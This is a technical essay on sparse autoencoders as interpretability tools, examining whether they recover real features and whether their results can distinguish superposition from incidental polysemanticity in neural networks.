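Retraining a large model to get cleaner neurons is expensive, so researchers usually try to separate its features after training. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simpler network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as sums of a few directions. Researchers adopted SAEs because of superposition. If features instead share neurons by chance, an SAE can still separate most of them, but it needs far fewer directions, and a simpler method may work just as well.

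### Encoder, dictionary and sparsity

For an activation vector h with m numbers, an SAE computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder, on the first line, turns h into a list z of latents. Each latent has a matching column in the matrix D, called the dictionary. Each column is a direction in the layer's space. The decoder scales each column by its latent, then sums the scaled columns and a constant vector c to get ĥ, which should be close to h. If the SAE works as intended, each latent corresponds to one feature, and its column is that feature's direction.

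Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared distance is the reconstruction term. The sum is the sparsity term, which is an L1 penalty because latents are never negative. The columns of D have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns, without reducing the number of active latents.

The penalty also makes the active latents too small. If h consists of one dictionary direction with strength f, the latent value z that minimises (f − z)² + λz is f − λ/2. Shi and colleagues describe several designs that avoid this. A top-k SAE, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input, so researchers choose the number of active latents directly.

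### Assumptions taken from superposition

An SAE can only find features that fit its design. Its decoder adds up fixed directions, so each feature has to correspond to one direction in the layer. Its sparsity term makes sense only if few features are present at a time. Researchers make the dictionary wider than the layer because they expect more features than dimensions. Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most m directions for a layer with m dimensions, which is too few if the layer represents more than m features.

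*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* illustrates the format with a sentence the model should complete with "burglary". The activation vector just before that word might be a weighted sum of a "muddy footprint" direction and a "broken window" direction. The coefficients are never negative, on the grounds that the opposite of a feature's direction would often mean something completely different.

Some evidence suggests that activations add up in this way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image model's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the model's vector for a picture that contained both. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the pixels did no better than the baseline. The sample is small, and it tests whole objects instead of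 the many smaller features a model might use.

Other evidence conflicts with the SAE format, which represents each feature as a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe language models that represent the days of the week and the months as circles in two-dimensional subspaces. An SAE has to approximate such a circle with several separate directions. They add that some researchers interpret these circles as correlated one-dimensional features that the layer has compressed.

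The incidental model fits most of the assumptions behind SAEs. Each feature has a direction, and each input contains only one feature. An SAE can therefore work on such a layer, but the layer doesn't have more features than dimensions, so the usual reason for making the dictionary wide doesn't apply.

### Reading features from a known dictionary

Suppose researchers already know the direction of every feature and only want the feature values. If there are more features than dimensions, many different lists of values produce the same activation vector. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that sparsity can resolve this ambiguity. If at most k of n features are present, and their directions are suitable, it's enough for the layer to have

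m = O(k log(n/k))

dimensions. The decoder has to search through all the lists of values that reproduce h and pick the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a million features and 100 present at a time, k log(n/k) is about 920, ignoring constants.

A decoder that doesn't search needs more width. According to Shi and colleagues, the width needed for a single linear map to read out every feature grows nearly with the square of k. For the same k and n, k² log n is about 138,000, again ignoring constants. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear step, so the formula for a search doesn't apply to it. Shi and colleagues give no general width for such encoders, because it depends on the nonlinearity and on how the features are distributed.

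Feature directions are suitable for compressed sensing if the layer roughly preserves the length of every combination of a few features, so that two different sparse lists of feature values can't give the same vector. Random directions usually meet this condition, but an antipodal pair doesn't, because equal amounts of its two features cancel. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues often learned antipodal pairs, so compressed sensing doesn't guarantee recovery of their features, even with a known dictionary and a perfect search. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it's poorly understood whether trained SAE dictionaries meet such conditions.

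### Learning the dictionary

In a trained network, the feature directions are unknown too. Sparse coding, a classical method, finds them by repeatedly searching for the sparsest way to build each activation vector from the current dictionary, then adjusting the dictionary to fit the vectors better. Searching separately for every vector is slow, so an SAE replaces the search with a single pass through its encoder.

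A sparse autoencoder's encoder loses accuracy because it projects onto fixed directions and applies a threshold instead of searching for the fewest features that explain a vector. Suppose five features point to the corners of a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If feature 1 is present alone with a value of 3, the projection onto feature 2's direction is 3 × 0.31 = 0.93. If feature 2 is present alone with a value of 0.9, the projection is 0.9. A threshold high enough to ignore the interference from feature 1 therefore also misses feature 2. Tilting the encoder's direction away from one neighbour increases interference from the other. A search would get both cases right, because a single feature direction explains each vector exactly.

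Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that SAEs fall short of optimal recovery for this reason, and report that more complex encoders recovered features better. Whether researchers should use such encoders is less clear. Shi and colleagues describe the argument that if only a slow search could find a feature, the network's later layers might not be able to use it either, so a simple encoder would be a reasonable filter. They say the researchers who made this argument did not test it.

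A sparse autoencoder learns features most easily when each input contains only one. Each activation vector then lies along a feature direction, and the L1 penalty helps the autoencoder find that direction. When a weighted sum of unit vectors equals an activation vector, the coefficients add up to at least the activation vector's length, and they equal it only if all the unit vectors point the same way. The penalty is therefore lowest when a dictionary column points along the input's feature. This holds whether or not the feature directions overlap, as long as the encoder can compute the right latents.

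### Recovery results and their limits

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an SAE recovers known features from a layer in superposition. Their SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and it uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They prove that the true feature directions minimise its loss if the overlapping features form antipodal pairs or polygons. But an SAE with the right directions can still give the wrong values, as two of their examples show:

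| Arrangement | True feature values | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 has its own dimension, features 2 and 3 form an antipodal pair | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

In the example with the antipodal pair, feature 2 is the strongest in the input, but the strongest latent belongs to feature 1. The reconstruction is still perfect, so the loss does not reveal the problem. For the three features in a plane, a search would do a little better, finding the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reproduce the activation vector exactly. Each value is still 0.3 too low, because equal amounts of all three features cancel.

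These errors disappear when at most one feature is present and no two directions overlap positively. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions then give the right values. Their claim that no other solution is as good when there are as many latents as features can't be right in general, because their loss has no sparsity term. Suppose two neurons, A and B, store four features, one in the positive and one in the negative direction of each neuron. Rotating all four dictionary columns by 45 degrees still allows perfect reconstruction. The vector (1, 0), for example, is the sum of two rotated columns with latents of 0.71 each. The latents for this input sum to 1.41 with the rotated dictionary and to 1 with the true one, so with an L1 penalty only the true one is optimal.

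The condition on overlaps also limits the superposition the result covers to two features per dimension, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps with one another. Cui and colleagues ran a test on synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions. Each latent responded to fewer features as the features became sparser, which agrees with the theory, but at most 40 of the 200 features could meet its condition.

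The sparsity requirement is even harder to meet. If each of a million features is present in only one input out of 10,000, an average input still contains 100 of them, but the theorem requires almost every input to contain at most one. When Cui and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M, they allowed 32 active latents per input, so they evidently didn't expect its activations to be that sparse.

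*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* has a more positive result for a different way of training SAEs. Instead of an L1 penalty, the method adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often the latent is active. It provably recovers every feature if the activations are sparse, non-negative mixtures of the features, the SAE has at least the n² latents mentioned earlier, and some further conditions hold. A version of the method also worked on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, where its latents were more consistent between training runs than those of a top-k SAE.

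*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a third result, by Tang and colleagues, who used a simplified SAE loss that is valid when features are sparse enough. Only the true features minimise this simplified loss. Most older theorems about dictionary learning likewise assume a particular data-generating process and prove recovery for it. How well any of these results applies to a trained network depends on how closely the network's activations fit the assumed process.

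### A neuron with two signs

In the network of Lecomte and colleagues, a benign collision gives a neuron the activation

h = x₁ − x₂

where x₁ might be the value of the dog feature and x₂ the value of the airplane feature. An SAE can separate them with two latents, z₁ = ReLU(h) and z₂ = ReLU(−h), whose directions are +1 and −1. As with the antipodal pair in the toy model, only z₁ is active for a dog alone and only z₂ for an airplane alone. The neuron is polysemantic, but each latent responds to one feature.

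If a dog and an airplane are both present with value 1, h is 0 and neither latent is active. No dictionary can recover the two features, because the neuron's activation is the same as for an empty image. If the dog has value 1 and the airplane 0.4, h is 0.6, the same as for a weaker dog with no airplane. The SAE reconstructs h perfectly in every case, so a low loss doesn't show that it found both features. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, the dog latent is inactive or too weak in 1% of the inputs that contain a dog.

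The example needs a layer whose activations can be negative, because a hidden ReLU would set the airplane feature's negative activations to zero before they reached the SAE. It doesn't depend on why the features share the neuron. If the layer had more features than dimensions and stored these two as an antipodal pair on this neuron, the SAE would find the same two latents and lose the same inputs. The accounts differ in how many latents the whole layer needs.

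### How large should the dictionary be?

The earlier incidental layer has 256 features and 1,024 neurons, about 16 of which are shared. An SAE with 256 latents, a quarter of the number of neurons, can represent all the features.

Researchers usually choose a much larger number. The SAEs that Cui and colleagues trained on Pythia had 32 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. The table compares the incidental example with a layer of the same width that stores 4,096 features in superposition:

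| | Sharing by chance | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Features | 256 | 4,096 |
| Latents needed | 256 | 4,096 |
| Latents per feature at 32 times the layer's width | 128 | 8 |

Ideally, the surplus latents would never become active. Cui and colleagues count this as full recovery, because all the true features are represented and the extra latents are zero. But training can also make the extra latents active. Suppose a dog feature and a grass feature have perpendicular directions and often occur together, each with value 1. If each has its own latent, the L1 penalty is 2. An extra latent along the diagonal between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with a penalty of 1.41. After training, this latent can represent dogs on grass while the dog latent represents dogs elsewhere, so the dog feature is split across two latents.

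The 256 features form 32,640 pairs. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 32,512 left after assigning one to each feature, which is almost enough for every pair. A latent for a pair is useful only if the two features occur together. No two features do in the data of Lecomte and colleagues, so this kind of splitting has no benefit there. The L1 penalty still doesn't prevent exact duplicates, because it is the same for one latent at 1 as for two identical latents at ½.

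*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about co-occurrence in a more general setting. It argues that both splitting and hedging, in which one latent mixes several features, depend on how often two features occur together, not on whether they do so more often than chance. Both can also appear in narrow SAEs, so a small dictionary isn't a complete remedy. A dictionary with fewer latents than features has to drop or mix some features.

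For top-k SAEs, the number of active latents, k, also matters. If each input contains one feature but k is 32, the limit barely constrains the code. The rotated dictionary from the earlier example, which needs only two latents at a time, would reconstruct the activations just as well as the true one.

### Is a dictionary necessary?

In the incidental example, researchers could skip the SAE and treat the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate latents. This gives 2,048 candidates without any training. Of these, 256 would each respond to one feature, and the rest would always be zero. This method would lose features that cancel each other, but so would an SAE.

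A perfect reconstruction doesn't show that this simple method has worked. The positive and negative halves of the neurons always reproduce the activation vector exactly, even if the layer stores thousands of overlapping features. Researchers would have to check whether each half responds to a single feature. In a layer with 4,096 features and 1,024 neurons, some halves would have to respond to more than one feature, because there are only 2,048 halves.

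The simple method also depends on the L1 penalty in the network's own training, which aligned the features with the neurons. If the layer has a rotated basis, researchers first need to find the right axes. They could do this with an SAE or with independent component analysis, an older method that looks for up to m directions whose signals vary independently. Independent component analysis would treat a signed pair as one axis, so they would still need to separate its positive and negative sides.

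A dictionary may still be needed when a network has enough neurons for every feature. In the network of Adler and colleagues, eight clauses shared 16 ReLU neurons, and most neurons responded positively to several clauses, so splitting each neuron by sign wouldn't separate the clauses. An SAE with a direction for each clause's set of neurons might separate them, and it would need only about eight latents.

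### Tools that work against one kind

*Incidental polysemanticity* makes a similar point about interpretability tools in general, arguing that some should work for one kind of polysemanticity and not the other. Its first example is tools that assume encodings are linear, which may work less well when nonlinearities are present.

In the linear network of Lecomte and colleagues, this isn't a problem for an SAE. It could be in their other scenario, where neuron A is active for both dogs and airplanes, and neurons B and C show whether the photo is of animals or of the sky. The dog and airplane features then share one direction, along neuron A, so no dictionary can have a separate direction for each feature. An SAE with three latents could copy the neurons, leaving A polysemantic. With four, it could use the direction (1, 1, 0) for dogs in animal photos and (1, 0, 1) for airplanes in sky photos.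 That would separate dogs from airplanes, but each of those latents would mix an object with its context.

Adding neurons, the post's second example, takes a lot of compute but is an effective remedy for superposition in a layer without a privileged basis. It is a much less realistic remedy for incidental collisions, which become rarer only slowly as the layer widens.

Cui and colleagues propose reweighting the SAE's loss as a remedy for superposition, with less weight on errors for more polysemantic neurons. On Pythia-160M, this raised a score for how well short descriptions predict each latent's activity by an average of 3.8 percentage points. They couldn't measure polysemanticity directly, so they treated neurons with higher variance as more monosemantic. This can fail when a neuron represents two features with opposite signs. If each feature is independently present with probability p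 and value 1, a neuron with one feature has variance p(1 − p), while a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ has twice that, so the polysemantic neuron would get more weight.

Because incidental polysemanticity depends on the initial weights and the course of training, Lecomte and colleagues suggest that small changes to training might remove it without a new architecture. For a neuron with two features, they propose copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the layer's output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training. They hope that each copy will end up with one of the features.

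Their equations suggest this would work only half of the time. In their network, the incoming and outgoing weights are the same, so each copy would start with a weight of about 0.71 for one feature and −0.71 for the other. The L1 penalty would then make the copies compete for each feature, and the copy whose weight the noise had made slightly larger would win. The noise is independent for the two features, so both would end up on the same copy with probability ½. Of 16 collisions, about 8 would survive one round and 4 would survive two.

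The competition could also take longer than the "few more steps" they mention. If the noise makes the two weights differ by 0.01, and λ is 0.00001 as in their simulations, it would take roughly 300,000 steps. Features that sometimes occur together would separate more reliably, because the reconstruction error would also push them apart.

In the incidental example, the layer has 784 idle neurons, so the copies can replace idle ones without widening the layer. A layer under capacity pressure has no idle neurons, so adding a copy would widen it, and a feature that the network had previously dropped might take up part of the new space.

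## Can results from sparse autoencoders show where polysemanticity came from?

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on many language models, and people can describe a large share of the resulting latents in a short phrase. Researchers often take this as evidence of superposition. If each interpretable latent is a feature of the network, a layer with a few thousand dimensions and tens of thousands of interpretable latents must represent more features than it has dimensions. Its neurons would then be polysemantic because the layer has more features than neurons.

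The number of latents is weak evidence on its own that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, because researchers choose that number before training. A latent can also be easy to describe without matching anything the network learned, and several latents can represent one feature. Even if a layer is in superposition, some of its neurons may have become polysemantic by chance.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

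Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE can score well without learning its dictionary directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The frozen-decoder version kept its dictionary at random values. The soft-frozen-decoder version let each dictionary direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The frozen-encoder version kept its encoder weights random, so training could change only the dictionary and each latent's activation threshold.

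The table shows the results for one SAE design in layer 12. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how well the best latent, or the best five, can detect a concept such as positive sentiment; guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" to test whether this changes the country the model names without changing other facts.

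| Version | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Latents of the soft-frozen version were also nearly as easy to describe as those of the fully trained one, with AutoInterp scores of 0.88 and 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs, but they take the best restricted version for each score, and no single version matches on all of them. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5, barely below the frozen decoder's 0.55. Across three layers of two models, the fully trained SAEs were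 significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so those without a significant difference are weak evidence that there was none.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction lying within the allowed range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a latent can move far towards a feature without reaching it. Even with a limit of 0.95, the strictest they tried, a latent can reach 0.31.

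Descriptions and probes also depend only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and the versions with a restricted decoder still had a trained encoder. Their latents could therefore detect real properties of the text while writing in nearly random directions. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents had an AutoInterp score above 0.7. The controls show that high scores don't establish that the dictionary directions are the network's feature directions, but they leave open whether the latents detect real properties of the text.

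Some tests distinguish trained SAEs from those with frozen decoders more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 small had to work out who receives something in a sentence. The experiment tested whether a few edits to the latents could reproduce the effect of changing the names. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

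### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the dictionary. They took Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which words activated them.

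In the largest model, latents from the trained and random networks scored about the same, but the gap was wider in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent meaning, and scores fell to near chance. The scoring method can therefore produce low scores, but latents from a random network can still score well.

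Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers compute more abstract properties. The usual scores did not capture this difference.

The random networks complicate the argument from latent counts, because they may really be in superposition. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the largest of these models has 4,096 dimensions. If every token gets its own random vector, the vectors have to overlap. The network then has more token directions than dimensions before any training, because its designers chose a vocabulary larger than its width. An SAE that finds these directions has found superposition that did not arise because it lowered the loss.

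Heap and colleagues also tested whether random networks preserve or create this kind of structure. Multiplying the activations by a random matrix preserves it, since each feature direction becomes another direction. When they passed inputs without any sparse features through a small random network, SAEs reconstructed the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs did contain such features. Sparse reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a layer holds many sparse features.

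SAEs can still find structure that comes from training. Shi and colleagues report a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which a transformer learned chess from lists of moves. The best SAEs scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board from their latents, while SAEs for a random transformer scored 0.01. Simple probes trained on the activations scored 0.98, so the best SAEs missed some of the board information in the activations. In chess, researchers can check the results against the actual board, but ordinary text has no such known answer.

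### More latents than features, or fewer

Feature splitting, in which several latents represent parts of one feature, can raise the number of latents far above the number of features. In the earlier example, one latent responded to dogs on grass and another to dogs elsewhere. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a similar pattern they call sharding, in which latents have almost the same dictionary direction but are active on different inputs. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but on the test text they were active 316 and 57 times respectively and only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the network's activations had a similar effect on its output.

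Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of pairs of latents with similar dictionary directions were active in largely separate places. A researcher who counted both latents in such a pair as features would count the same direction twice.

Absorption can hide a feature. Suppose the network has perpendicular directions for "animal" and "dog", and both have value 1 in every photo of a dog. As with dogs and grass, one latent along the diagonal between the two directions can reconstruct the photo with a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents. If the dog latent takes that direction, the animal latent responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. If every kind of animal has such a latent, the animal latent is no longer needed and may disappear, although the network still represents "animal".

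Hedging also hides features, because one latent then stands for several. Shi and colleagues cite a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries in which increasing the dictionary width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and descriptions for every SAE design, but made absorption worse for all designs except one.

An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows that an SAE can have far more latents than the number of true features it recovers. They generated data with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Another design, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs, explained about 67% of the variance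 but recovered only 3 features.

When some features were much rarer than others, the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and three other designs recovered only 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. All four still explained about 71% of the variance. These data are unusually crowded, with 20 active features for 100 dimensions, whereas the Gemma SAEs in the table used about 160 active latents for 2,304. Still, the experiment shows that a dictionary can miss most of the features in a layer that is certainly in superposition. Comparing the number of features or latents found with the number of neurons gives only weak evidence for or against superposition.

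### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

If two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random seeds contain the same latent, the latent probably didn't come from either dictionary's starting weights. It could still reflect something simple in the data, such as the identity of a token. Dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights could agree for the same reason.

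Agreement between dictionaries trained on the same network doesn't show whether its neurons came to share features by chance. If one neuron responds to both dogs and airplanes, both dictionaries would find those features on it, whether they ended up there because the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own or because of its initial weights. To test for chance, researchers have to train the network from different seeds, then check that differences between the resulting dictionaries don't come from the dictionaries' own seeds.

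Sparse autoencoders often learn different features from the same data, as Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). There are several possible reasons. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features may learn a different selection each time, which would fit superposition. A dictionary with spare latents may split the same features differently, which could happen even if the layer has a neuron for each feature.

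A third possibility is that the latents stay close to their random starting points. After 5% of training, most dictionary directions in one SAE trained by Korznikov and colleagues had barely turned, yet explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. Scores of trained SAEs also hardly varied between seeds (the standard deviation of explained variance at layer 12 was 0.001), so dictionaries can score the same even if their latents differ.

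Latents that recur across training runs are more useful for counting features than the full dictionary. If a layer had only 256 features, a wide enough dictionary should find roughly those 256 in every run, along with extra latents that differ between runs. But common features are probably more likely to recur, so counting only the recurring latents would tend to underestimate the number of features.

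### Polysemantic latents

The argument from latent counts assumes that each latent is monosemantic. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* shows why an SAE can reach a lower loss by mixing features that often occur together. Suppose a dictionary has two latents, which can both be active at once, for three perpendicular features: sky, wheels and headlights. Each feature has value 1 when present. Sky is common and gets its own latent. Wheels appear in 3% of images, headlights in 2%, and both together in 1.8%. The second latent then gives a lower reconstruction error if it combines wheels and headlights than if it represents only one of them.

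The other latent can represent wheels and leave out headlights, for an average squared error of 0.02, or it can represent wheels and headlights together. The merged latent has a squared error of 1 in the 1.2% of images with only wheels and the 0.2% with only headlights, for an average of 0.014, so merging is better. If wheels and headlights occurred independently at their current rates, they would rarely appear together, and merging would give an average error of 0.049. In this example, merging beats leaving out headlights exactly when wheels appear more often with headlights than without them.

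The paper's theory assumes perpendicular features, so the layer it describes has a dimension for every feature. The latents become polysemantic because the dictionary is too narrow, or because it may use too few latents at once. In a small simulation, a dictionary with three latents for four features started out nearly monosemantic and became polysemantic as its error fell. This is capacity pressure, but in the dictionary rather than in the network. (The figure's caption places the four perpendicular directions in two dimensions, which is impossible, so some detail of the set-up must be wrong.)

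The proofs also assume that each latent is an exact sum of true features, with no biases, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to trained SAEs. The same paper tested whether popular interpretability scores get worse when an SAE reconstructs better with fewer active latents. On one set of SAEs, AutoInterp improved instead in 89% of the relevant pairs. I would give this percentage little weight, because the theorem is about the best SAE possible at each level, and a badly trained SAE can be worse than another in every respect.

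Zhang and Wang looked for polysemantic latents in more than 600 trained SAEs. They ranked latents by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a latent accounts for. A language model described each latent, then used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they activated it. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. For the most dominant quarter of latents, the model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

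The difference is small and wasn't significant for two of the seven SAE designs. A latent can also be hard to describe because it represents something broad or subtle, not because it has several meanings. But Zhang and Wang found a similar deficit in synthetic data with known features, which didn't rely on a language model's judgment. The ten most frequently active latents account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, so dominant latents matter more than their number suggests, and a dictionary can look clean on average while the latents it uses most mix several meanings.

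### The dictionary as an incidental model

An SAE is a wide autoencoder with random initial weights, often trained with an L1 penalty. This is close to the network in which Lecomte and colleagues found incidental polysemanticity, so could two features end up on one latent by chance? The two networks differ in several ways:

| | Network of Lecomte and colleagues | Typical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values | Positive or negative | Never negative |
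| Input | One feature at a time | An activation vector that may mix many features |
| Output | Feature values, after a final ReLU | The activation vector, with no final ReLU |
| Weights | The same for encoding and decoding | Usually separate |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty | L1 penalty or a limit on active latents |
| Features | Known, at most one per neuron | Unknown |

The hidden values matter most. A latent can't be negative, so benign collisions can't occur and the n²/(4m) estimate doesn't apply to SAEs.

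Two features could still share a latent if both activate it, but this raises the loss. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and the latent's dictionary direction lies halfway between them. When one feature is present alone with value 1, the error is smallest if the latent's value is 0.71, and the squared error is then ½. A second latent could remove that error. Training will separate the features if another latent responds to either of them, but a latent that is inactive on every input gets no gradient, so it can't learn to represent one of them. A mixed latent could therefore survive in a dictionary with many inactive latents. In the trained Gemma SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, only 0.1% of latents were inactive, so this is unlikely to be common there.

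Their experiment with 3,200 synthetic features comes fairly close to a direct test. There was one latent per feature, which was enough for the top-k SAE to represent nearly all of them. The design that recovered only 3 features must have learned directions that mostly lie between features. The mixing was a byproduct of training getting stuck if that design's loss was higher than the separated solution's, and an adaptation to the SAE's own objective if it was lower. However, the features overlap heavily, which makes them difficult to separate even without chance collisions. A cleaner test would use perpendicular features, give the dictionary more latents than features, and check whether any mixed latents change with the seed.

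### What a convincing test would need

Testing where polysemantic neurons come from requires studying a layer that has neurons. Korznikov et al. and Heap et al. trained their SAEs on the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so even a perfect count of its features would be little evidence about why neurons elsewhere in the network are polysemantic.

Researchers could train sparse autoencoders of increasing width, from different seeds, on a layer with a nonlinearity on each neuron. They would keep the latents that recur, merge those that share a direction, and check that removing each one changes the network's output in the way its description predicts. Running the same steps on a network with random weights would show how many of these latents come from the data and architecture alone. If the number of remaining latents keeps growing with the width of the autoencoder, it doesn't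 yet measure the number of features in the network.

If the count settles well above the number of neurons and the features pass all these checks, some neurons must carry more than one feature. The count doesn't show which neurons do, or whether the network shares neurons more than it has to. Researchers could use the dictionary to study both questions, because each dictionary direction has one entry per neuron and so shows which neurons carry a feature. They could compare these entries across networks with different seeds and widths, and check whether important features share neurons less often, as expected under capacity pressure.

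The procedure should first work on networks where the cause of polysemanticity is known. These could include the incidental network with 256 features and 1,024 neurons, and a network of the same width that stores 4,096 features. Whoever runs the analysis shouldn't know which is which. If a dictionary with 32,768 latents finds thousands of apparent features in the incidental network, the same result in a language model can't count as evidence of superposition.
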